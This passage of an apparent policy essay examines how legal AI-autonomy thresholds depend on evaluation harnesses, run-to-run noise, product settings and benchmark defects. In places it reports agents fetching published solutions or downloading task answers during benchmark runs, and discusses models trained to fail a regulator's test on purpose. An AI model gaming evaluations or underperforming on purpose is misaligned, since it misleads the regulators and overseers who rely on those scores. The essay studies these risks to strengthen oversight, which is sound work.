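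A frozen setting can also favor one model over another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both temperatures tried. A regulator that fixed the temperature at zero to make runs more repeatable would lower the first model's score by 11 points and leave the second's about the same. The regulator would do better to freeze a rule, such as using the temperature the developer publicly recommends to customers.

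The test machine also affects scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran one command-line benchmark on six hardware configurations and found a 6-point gap between the least and most generous. Moderate extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes, but very generous resources let agents solve problems they couldn't solve before.

Liu and Han (2026) encountered several of the other problems while comparing coding harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Popular harnesses release new versions more than twice a day, so a regulator that named a product without archiving a copy would soon be testing with different software. One harness downloaded its search program at first use, which failed on an offline machine. In early runs that allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 312 of 439 trials. They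 passed 96% of those trials, compared with 71% of the trials in which they never used the network.

### Repeating, reproducing and reaching the same verdict

A laboratory repeats a result when it reruns the same model in the same setup and gets about the same score. Another laboratory reproduces the result when it follows the published specification on its own machines and gets about the same score. To reach the same verdict, two laboratories only need scores on the same side of the threshold.

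Two laboratories can reach the same verdict without getting similar scores, and similar scores don't guarantee the same verdict. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If the laboratories measure 20% and 25%, both clear the model, even though the second hasn't reproduced the first's score very well. If they measure 59.8% and 60.2%, the scores are almost identical, but only the first laboratory clears the model.

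Even a perfectly frozen harness wouldn't give identical results on repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, did not remove the variation. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that rounding depends on the hardware, the number of requests a server processes together, and the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

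One early difference can determine whether a run succeeds. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

A laboratory can average out this kind of noise by running the test more times, but that won't correct for an inference engine that always lowers the score. Before testing a new model, each laboratory could therefore test an older open model whose score in *r* is well established, as it would check a balance with a known weight.

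### How often chance would change the verdict

Suppose a model's true score is 58%, meaning its average over endless reruns of the official tasks in *r*, and the threshold is 60%. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score from one run through all the tasks, and *n* the number of runs the regulator averages. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance that the measured score reaches the threshold is

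*P* = 1 − Φ((60 − 58) × √*n* / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed on 500 tasks was 1.5 points. On 100 similar tasks it would be √5 times as large, or about 3.4.

| Chance of wrongly reaching 60% | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 28% | 9% |
| 5 runs | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 runs | 3% | Under 0.01% |

With 100 tasks and a single run, the regulator would wrongly restrict this model more than a quarter of the time. (The true figure is a little higher, since a score on 100 tasks can only be a whole number.) A model with a true score of 62% would score below the threshold just as often. Two laboratories that each tested the first model once would reach different verdicts about 40% of the time.

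More runs help a great deal when a model's true score is two points from the threshold, but a model whose true score is exactly at the 60% threshold has roughly an even chance of being restricted however many runs the regulator pays for. A statute therefore has to say who gets the benefit of the doubt, for example by restricting a model only if its score exceeds the threshold by more than the margin of error.

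The regulator also has to limit retests. If each attempt at clearance is a single run through 500 tasks, a model with a 62% success rate has a 9% chance of being cleared each time. A firm that could submit it ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one clearance.

The noise also depends on the model. A model that always solves the same 58 of 100 tasks scores 58% every time, but one with a 58% chance on each task scores at least 60% in more than a third of single runs. Researchers at Princeton University stress this difference in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US standards agency's draft guidance on automated testing. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that a single run can considerably overstate or understate an agent's performance. They want the agency to make repeated runs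 a basic requirement and to treat consistency separately from accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly, so a regulator shouldn't count on better models to remove the noise.

Even with a frozen harness, the statute has to specify whether autonomy means solving a task at least once in several attempts, on average, or every time. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and 16% in all five. A law with a 50% threshold would restrict the model if one success in five attempts were enough, but not if the law used the average or required success in all five.

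### What a frozen harness buys

If switching harnesses changed results no more than running the test again, freezing the harness would add little to reproducibility. To test this, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a command line. They also reran every model in at least one harness without changing anything. All seven models attempted 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, and four of them also attempted the other 447 usable tasks.

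On the hard tasks, rerunning changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and switching the harness changed the same share. Switching the model changed 26%. On the larger set, two harnesses were compared on the same model twelve times, and in eight of those comparisons the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every step.

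For many models, then, a regulator could freeze any of these harnesses and get a similar score, but for some the differences were large. Qwen3.8-27B passed 78% of the larger set in Claude Code, 79% in mini-SWE-agent and 70% in OpenCode, probably in part because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. If the threshold were 75%, a regulator that had frozen OpenCode would clear the model. Other laboratories would probably reproduce that result, but the clearance would be false if customers could use either of the other harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

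Even with a frozen harness, a model near the threshold can get different verdicts on different runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 82.7% of the larger set in its first run in mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in its second. If the threshold were 82%, the regulator would restrict the model after the first run and clear it after the second.

These results come mostly from software repair with three well-built harnesses, and some earlier experiments found much larger differences on other work. The hard set is also too small to rule out moderate effects, since Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks. Even so, the results show that freezing the harness is more useful for preventing disputes and rare large errors than for reducing everyday noise. It also makes costs more predictable, because one model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive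 harness as in the cheapest.

### What happened when METR changed its test

METR's time-horizon measurements are the closest working example of a reference harness, though not a strict one, because METR chooses among several general harnesses after trying each new model on development tasks. But METR applies the same procedure to many firms' models, and in January 2026 it had to replace its test, as any regulator with a frozen test eventually would.

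METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to the UK institute's Inspect. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. To isolate the effect of the new software, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

| 50% time horizon in minutes | Old version | New version | Old tasks, new software |
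|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | not reported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 270 |

The estimates changed by between −57% and +55%. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the software, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but a statute with a single threshold would not account for those intervals. If the law had set its threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have gone from cleared to restricted without any change to the model.

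A regulator would also struggle to treat old and new models alike. METR left out some older models because they were no longer publicly available and others because they would have needed major changes to the harness. A law could require firms to keep every cleared model available for retesting, and require the regulator to run the old and new versions of the harness side by side for a while before retiring the old one.

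The regulator would also need to freeze the scoring formula. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting in March 2026 cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. A law that used this formula could therefore restrict a model because it sometimes failed easy tasks, so a plain percentage of completed tasks would be safer.

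But freezing a test also preserves its mistakes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points and hardly changed their ranking. A regulator that only wanted to rank models could leave such errors alone, but one with a fixed threshold would clear some models because broken tasks lowered their scores. Such a regulator therefore needs a procedure for correcting the test and deciding whether a correction reopens old verdicts.

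### Locking the harness or disclosing it

In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues accept locking the harness, which stops a firm from using a better one to improve its result, but they don't want this to become the only way to compare models. A locked harness suits some models better than others and hides improvements that users will get from better harnesses. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that firms would stick to a common harness, because firms compete partly on this software.

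Their alternative is a "Harness Card" that discloses the whole configuration under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and governance (permissions and points of human approval). They also propose that evaluators test at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the harness.

Their own experiment used three models and three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs of each combination.

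| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The full harness adds checks on each step, detection of repeated actions, and the ability to return to an earlier state. The models rank differently under each harness, but within each one they differ by at most 5 points, and with 100 tasks and two runs much of that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the changes in ranking as evidence of real interaction between model and harness. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal harness to the full one are much harder to attribute to chance. With a threshold of 60%, a regulator would restrict all three models if it fixed the full harness and none if it fixed either of the simpler ones.

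For a legal threshold, a locked harness that the regulator discloses in full is better than relying on firms to disclose their own. The law needs a single verdict on each model, which disclosure alone wouldn't provide. A firm could also choose the minimal harness, describe it honestly and still be cleared. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not deal with firms that choose a harness strategically. Occasional tests in other harnesses would help show whether the locked one still measures autonomy fairly.

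### Training for the test and against it

Once the regulator publishes *r*, developers can train their models on it. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a law that restricts high-scoring models gives them more reason to train a model to do badly in *r* and well elsewhere.

A firm could deliberately train its model to recognise the official prompts and fail, but it could also get a similar result without any bad intent. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. A model trained intensively in the firm's own product could therefore score low in the regulator's harness, *r*, and be cleared even though it works very well for customers. An investigator who found this gap between test and product performance would have trouble proving what the firm had intended.

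To look for deliberate failure, a regulator could reword the prompts and rename the tools without changing what they do. The Princeton researchers recommend similar variations for measuring robustness, and they found that agents often do worse after harmless changes in wording. A lower score after rewording would therefore be little evidence of deliberate failure, but a much higher score would give the regulator good reason to investigate.

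Published tasks can also leak into training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure leading models, partly because of this contamination, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Under a restrictive law, leaked tasks would mostly hurt the firm, since they raise its model's score and could cause the model to be wrongly restricted.

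If a model does better on public tasks than on hidden ones, that suggests the public tasks leaked into its training data, but doesn't prove it. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model may instead be good at the few optimisation problems among them.

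### The European car test

Carmakers faced much the same incentive under the New European Driving Cycle, the laboratory procedure the EU used to measure new cars' fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. A low figure helped the firm, as it does in an autonomy test. Testing in a laboratory was meant to make results reproducible and comparable. Regulators had last amended the procedure in the 1990s.

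*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official figures with data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap was 39%. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated road emissions fell by only about 10%.

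Much of the growth in the gap between official and real-world car emissions came after 2009, when the EU set binding limits and carmakers had more to gain from a low official figure. Tietge and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that carmakers' use of loopholes and permitted tolerances explains most of the growth. For example, carmakers submitted their own values for driving resistance, and independent testers measured higher values. Laboratories also left the air conditioning off, although nearly every new car had it and drivers used it. An AI regulator would make similar mistakes if it left a setting to the firm or used a harness without tools that customers have.

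The car test's results stayed repeatable across laboratories even as they became less representative of actual driving. When testers closely copied approval conditions, they found much smaller discrepancies, with no marked growth over time, according to ICCT (2013). Firms that reported realistic figures were also at a disadvantage, because competitors with less realistic ones could meet the limits more cheaply.

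The comparison with cars is inexact because drivers rarely rebuild an engine, while a customer can move a model to a new harness in an afternoon. A model's real use could therefore diverge from its test conditions even faster than a car's. The gap in the car data also levelled off after 2015, perhaps because carmakers had used up most of the loopholes or faced closer scrutiny.

ICCT (2016) recommended keeping a laboratory test but adding road tests and random checks of production cars by independent bodies. US rules already required such random checks. ICCT (2017) found that the gap grew more slowly in the United States than in the EU, which fits the idea that independent checks help, although the two markets differ in many other ways. For AI, the equivalent would be to test the model version that customers receive, at random times and in a harness the firm didn't expect.

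### Keeping the harness secret

A regulator could make training against the test much harder by keeping the harness secret, but a firm can't properly contest a verdict if it can't see how the regulator reached it. A restricted firm would want to know whether its model failed to get credit for a correct answer, whether the server cut off responses, or whether a rival had easier conditions. These would be reasonable questions, since nearly a third of the tasks in a widely used public benchmark turned out to have defects. An independent expert could examine the harness on the firm's behalf, but the firm's own engineers are the people most likely to notice a problem with how the harness runs their model.

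The harness is also hard to keep secret. It sends its prompts to the model at every step, and a closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer could read most of the harness in its logs after the first official test. When METR runs its private tasks on open models, it requires the hosts to retain no data. With a closed model, a regulator would have to get the same promise from the firm it was testing, or obtain the weights and run the model itself.

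Publishing the harness and keeping the tasks secret makes more sense. A restricted firm could then check the software, try it on practice tasks and, after the verdict, see the full records of its own runs. The regulator would have to replace the tasks those records exposed, which would protect against leaked answers but not against a model that recognises the official prompts. To address this, the regulator could publish several versions of the harness with different wording and tool names, and draw one by lot after the firm had submitted its final model. The firm could still train its model to fail in all of them, but more versions would make this harder to do without also making the model worse for paying customers.

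## Testing in the developer's own product harness

A firm that sells an AI agent has already built a harness for its model. Under the product-harness rule, the regulator tests the model in that harness, so nobody has to search for the best one or design an official one. The statute still has to specify which product and settings to use, because large developers sell several products, each with several settings.

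### Which product, and at which setting

Let *P* be the set of products in which a firm offers model *m*, and let *e* be the settings a customer can choose, such as how long the model reasons before acting. A legislature could write the rule in at least three ways.

| Version of the rule | What testers run | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Default product | The main product *p*₀ with the settings *e*₀ that a new customer gets | *s*(*m*, *p*₀, *e*₀, *b*) |
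| Most capable setting | The main product with the best settings any customer can buy | max over *e* of *s*(*m*, *p*₀, *e*, *b*) |
| Any harness offered | Every product in *P*, at every setting | max over *p* in *P* and *e* of *s*(*m*, *p*, *e*, *b*) |

Each version in the table includes everything in the version above it, so the score can only stay the same or rise from one row to the next, apart from random variation.

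Firms choose default settings for commercial reasons. On October 10, 2026, the default reasoning effort was medium for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, according to *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of coding agents. A regulator who tested default products would compare one firm's product at medium effort with another's at low. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that more reasoning generally improves the output but takes longer and uses up customers' allowances faster. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium in March 2026, most users kept the new default, though it was easy to change. A test of the default product therefore describes ordinary use quite well, but may understate what a customer can get by changing one setting.

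The same model can also score very differently in two of a firm's products. MBABench 2.0, listed on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, is a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. If the law counted only the main product, a firm could name its weakest product as the main one, so "any harness offered" is the safest version for a legislature that chooses this rule.

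### A realistic setting or a measure of capability

When testers use a product harness to find out what customers will get, they leave the product as it is, including its approval prompts, refusals and bugs, and count any failures these cause. When they use it to find out what the model can do, they fix whatever gets in the model's way and try any other harness they think might work better.

Suppose an agent stops halfway through a task to ask the user for permission. In a test of realistic use, the pause shows that the product doesn't act alone at that step, but in a test of capability it is a spurious failure for testers to fix. The statute therefore has to specify which kind of test it requires.

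The case for testing in the developer's own product is strongest when the law regulates products as sold, because a high score in a research harness that customers don't use is weak evidence about those products. Testers also benefit from tuning the firm has already done. Anthropic says it spends time before each release optimising the harness and product for the new model. The firm only has to hand over software it already ships, which matters most to small firms that can't afford elicitation specialists. A firm that weakened its product to pass the test would risk losing customers, whereas a firm told to find the strongest elicitation could make little effort without that risk.

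But firms tune their products for speed, cost and conversation as well as for finishing tasks. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to use Codex only as a "common floor" for its models. A capability test should include at least a baseline in the interface users are likely to rely on, not just runs in a stripped-down one.

The score in Codex is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so if it falls short of the threshold, testers have to keep testing. The product-harness rule would clear the model at that point, as it clears Firm B's model in the invented two-firm case, because it treats the lower bound as an upper bound. OpenAI also gives evaluators separate guidance on maximum elicitation, which they would have little need for if Codex always produced the best score.

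### METR's comparison of February 2026

Some readers suspected that METR's time horizon estimates were too low, because METR mostly uses its general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, while developers have put enormous effort into Claude Code and Codex. To test this, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

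Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses. METR made small changes so that the products could run unattended, such as telling the agent how many tokens it had left and retrying requests that timed out. The researcher then checked for technical faults by reading transcripts from tasks where a product did much worse than METR's harness. METR rescored some correct answers that had been marked wrong only because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR also scanned all the runs for cheating.

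METR used a bootstrap to compare the results. It drew many random samples from the original results, with some tasks appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and recalculated the time horizons for each sample.

| Model | METR's harness | Product harness | Token budget | Samples in which the product did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
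| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, each harness did better in about half of samples. For GPT-5, Triframe did better in about 85% of samples, which favours it but isn't statistically significant. These percentages show how often a harness was ahead, but not by how much. Time horizon estimates have wide margins of error, so moderate differences could still exist. METR concludes only that the products don't make a huge difference, but a much smaller difference could decide whether a model crosses a fixed legal threshold.

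Several failures seemed to occur because the software was designed for a person who checks the work. Besides GPT-5's offers of further help to an absent user, METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. A user watching the screen might well have stopped the script.

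Claude Code's results were still improving near the token limit, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better there, but doubted that the switch would more than double the time horizon. METR also thought that adapting the products better, such as by prompting the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate gains.

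An earlier METR evaluation found a larger gap. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own general harness, but less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's product. The Codex figure was preliminary and came from a somewhat different set of tasks. If it is roughly right, a law restricting models with time horizons above two hours would apply to this model if it were tested in METR's harness, but not if it were tested in Codex.

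### The CORE-Bench result

CORE-Bench gave nearly the opposite result for the same model and product. In this benchmark, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce specific results. The benchmark's developers had tested many models in their own standard harness, CORE-Agent, before the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Code did far better. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, gives these scores.

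| Tasks solved (%) | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | About 42 |

With a threshold of 60%, a regulator would clear all four models using CORE-Agent but restrict two of them using Claude Code. Opus 4.1 ranks first in one harness and last in the other. The developers found eight tasks with grading errors and removed a ninth that agents could no longer complete, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. The fair comparison is still between its original scores of 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, since some of the failures in CORE-Agent may also have been grading errors.

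The quality of the general harness probably explains much of the difference between this result and METR's. CORE-Bench's developers suggest that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped older models but hindered more capable ones. METR, by contrast, had refined its main harness over many evaluations. A product can therefore do much better than an outdated general harness without outperforming a good one.

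*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on simulated email, calendar and document tasks. When agents got no instructions about the services, the developers' harnesses beat OpenClaw, a general harness, by 4 to 29 percentage points. When agents got the same detailed instructions in both kinds of harness, the gap was at most 6 points.

CORE-Bench's developers also suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. That could explain why Opus 4.5 gained so much while Opus 4.1 did worse. But METR also tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no advantage, so such tuning doesn't guarantee an advantage by itself. The type of work may also matter. Setting up and running someone else's code is a normal job for Claude Code's customers, while METR's suite includes long tasks that people would rarely leave an agent to do alone.

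### Newer comparisons

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired benchmark of command-line tasks, models mostly score a few points higher in their developers' own products than in a general harness. The scores below are from the official leaderboard by the Terminal-Bench team, which also makes the general harness Terminus 2.

| Tasks solved (%) | Developer's own product | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
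| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 |

The margins of error are 2 to 3 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest exception to the pattern is Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 8 points lower in Google's Gemini CLI than in Terminus 2. Under the product-harness rule, it would fall below a 72% threshold, although users could get 74% from a general harness.

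The advantage can change greatly from one model to the next. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.4 solved 77.3% of tasks in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2. For the much newer GPT-6 Astra, it gives 87.4% in Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page gives 87.3% in Terminus 2. (Different evaluators ran those two tests, so the match may be partly luck.)

Faulty tasks can also change which harness scores higher. On the unrepaired benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus 2. After the repairs, it scored 70.1% in Claude Code and 63.8% in Terminus 2. Some of the old tasks allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions, which may have hurt one harness more than the other.

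On other work, developers' products have often had little or no lead over other harnesses. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 software bugs. The model fixed 95.1% of them when run in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Code's lead was not statistically significant. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three firms' models on long AI research tasks in their native harnesses, in Claude Code and in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order every time, and each model's best-of-three score varied by at most 0.035 across harnesses.

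*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests models on building working agents for business customers, found larger but less consistent differences. Its score counts the worst of three builds for each case. With instructions to keep testing and improving the agent, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the benchmark's own harness. Without those instructions, it scored 51.7% in Claude Code and 55.7% in the benchmark's harness. GPT-5.5 scored higher in Codex than in the benchmark's harness both times, by 12 and 21 points. A few failed builds had a big effect on these figures.

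A developer's own product isn't always the best harness for its model. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a test of professional patent work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best in Anthropic's Claude Code, narrowly ahead of OpenClaw, while Anthropic's Opus did best in Hermes, a third-party harness.

### Third-party harnesses

The largest gains claimed for third-party harnesses need some caution. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an April blog post, lists five that beat Claude Code on the unrepaired benchmark, all running Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved 58.0% of tasks, and the others solved between 69.9% and 81.8%. ForgeCode ranked first, but Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode's agent had repeatedly downloaded a task's solution from the internet and put it in its own instructions. The Terminal-Bench team rescored those trials to zero. It also removed another firm's harness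 whose program contained encrypted solutions.

The update doesn't accuse the other four harnesses in the blog's list, and the repaired tasks might have raised their scores as well as Claude Code's. The size of their real lead is therefore uncertain. Better-controlled comparisons suggest that a good third-party product can roughly match the developer's. GitHub reports that its Copilot harness completes about as many tasks as Claude Code and Codex with the same models, though it has an obvious interest in that result. In Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* results, Copilot led Claude Code by 1.2 points with Opus 4.6 and trailed it by 2 points with Opus 4.7, with overlapping confidence intervals. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

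A low product score is therefore weak evidence about any model that outsiders can connect to other software.

### A capable model in a form-filling product

In a hypothetical case, Firm D sells a highly capable model only inside an assistant for insurance claims. There, the model can read a scanned claim and fill in a form, but has no command line or web browser. It would score 70% in a general harness but scores zero in the product, because it has no way to attempt the test's tasks.

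Under the product-harness rule, the regulator clears the model. As with Firm B, that is correct if the law covers products as sold. Otherwise, it is correct only while the model is used inside the product. The regulator should therefore clear the assistant, not the model, and record the model's own capability as untested rather than as zero, because nobody has measured it.

Suppose Firm D also offers the model through an API. API customers supply their own harnesses, so the claims assistant is still the only product harness. Read literally, the rule still clears the model, although many customers could now reach 70%. Even the "any harness offered" version fails, because an API gives access to a model without a complete harness.

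*ClawsBench* shows how much customers can improve an agent's performance by adding instructions. In OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 completed none of the ordinary office tasks without added instructions, and 63% after the researchers added guides to the services and some general rules. In Claude Code, its score rose from 17% to 64%. The researchers had refined the instructions on the same tasks, so the gains might be smaller on other tasks. Still, a test of Claude Code as shipped would have missed most of the performance a customer could get by writing good instructions.

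A statute could close this gap by covering every harness that customers are likely to connect, as the EU Code does with its standard of expected use. But testers would then need to find and compare those harnesses, which would make the rule much less simple.

### Downloadable weights with no product

A research group might publish a model's weights without releasing a product. There would then be no harness *p*, so the score *s*(*m*, *p*, *b*) would be undefined and the regulator could neither clear nor restrict the model. Exempting such models would be hard to defend, since anyone could run them in any harness.

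Testing a model in another firm's product gives unpredictable results. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash two hours to reconstruct five years of a fictional company's tax records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0 in both Claude Code and Codex, but 0.54 in OpenCode and 0.53 in micro-cc, which Salapa built. This result covers only one task. The choice between Claude Code and micro-cc hardly mattered for Opus 5.5, which scored almost 1 in both.

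Other open-weight models do very well in borrowed products. In *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about legal rules, three of four Qwen models were most accurate on a set of numerical questions when run in Claude Code. In *PatentAgentBench*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu, did best in Codex. A regulator who had to pick one borrowed product could therefore end up with a model's best harness or its worst. A statute needs a separate rule for models released as weights without a product, preferably one that requires tests in several general harnesses.

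Some developers of open-weight models ship their own harness. Liu and Han ran a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, where it solved 21 of 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three other harnesses they tested. But a developer could publish strong weights with a very poor product, and testing only that product would clear a model that users could immediately run in a better harness.

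### Product updates that change performance

A product's performance can change while its model stays the same. Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code in 2026 to three changes, none of which affected customers who used its API directly.

| Period | Change to the product | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 – April 7 | Lower default reasoning effort | Users found the product less intelligent |
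| March 26 – April 10 | A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 – April 20 | A prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | One evaluation fell by 3% |

A regulator testing through the API would have seen no change, and one testing the product would probably have missed the bug too, because automated runs seldom sit idle for an hour. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, and many of its staff were using a different build than the public. The changes also reached different groups of users on different schedules, so two laboratories testing Claude Code on the same day might have tested different versions.

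*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, using 50 software bugs and two runs per release. The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39% with no significant upward trend, and some of the earliest releases did best. Under a legal threshold of 35%, the same model would have moved back and forth between cleared and restricted.

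Part of that 16-point movement was noise. The two runs of each release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points in each release's average score. With that much noise, the scores of 35 identical releases would span about 10 points. Liu and Han found a much smaller effect in Claude Code, where a year-old release solved almost the same number of hard tasks with Opus 5 as the current one.

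Even if testers archived the tested release, most customers wouldn't stay on it, because most coding agents update automatically or press users to upgrade.

### A weak harness for the test and a strong one later

Firm E, also invented, submits a product with low reasoning effort, a tight limit on response length and no subagents. It scores 57%, and the regulator clears the model. A month later the firm reverses all three choices, and the score rises to 66%. If the clearance applies to the model, Firm E has formally broken no rule.

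Bad intent would be hard to prove because honest firms make similar changes. Anthropic lowered its default effort setting to reduce delays and shortened responses because a new model was too wordy. Firm E could give the same reasons for its weak product, then say it improved the product because customers complained.

The regulator could instead limit the clearance to the tested release and settings. Harnesses change too often for a full test of every later release to be practical. The law could require a short, fixed set of tests for each release and a full retest if the score rose by more than a set margin. Large firms may already have much of the data. Anthropic, for example, has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Random checks of the public version, like those on production cars, could verify the firms' reports.

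These measures still wouldn't stop Firm E from keeping its own product weak and letting a partner sell the strong harness. Customers would get the same 66%, but none of Firm E's own products would reach the threshold. To prevent this, the law would have to count harnesses built by other companies.

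## How fast each kind of test goes out of date

A clearance that is correct on the test date can become false later, because people keep finding better ways to use a model whose weights haven't changed. The faster they find them, the sooner a regulator has to test again.

### Measuring staleness

Let *B*(*m*, *t*) be the best score anyone can get from model *m* with the harnesses known at date *t*, at a fixed budget. Let *R*(*m*) be the score the regulator recorded at the test date *t*₀. Staleness is how much the gap between them has grown since the test:

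staleness(*t*) = [*B*(*m*, *t*) − *R*(*m*)] − [*B*(*m*, *t*₀) − *R*(*m*)] = *B*(*m*, *t*) − *B*(*m*, *t*₀)

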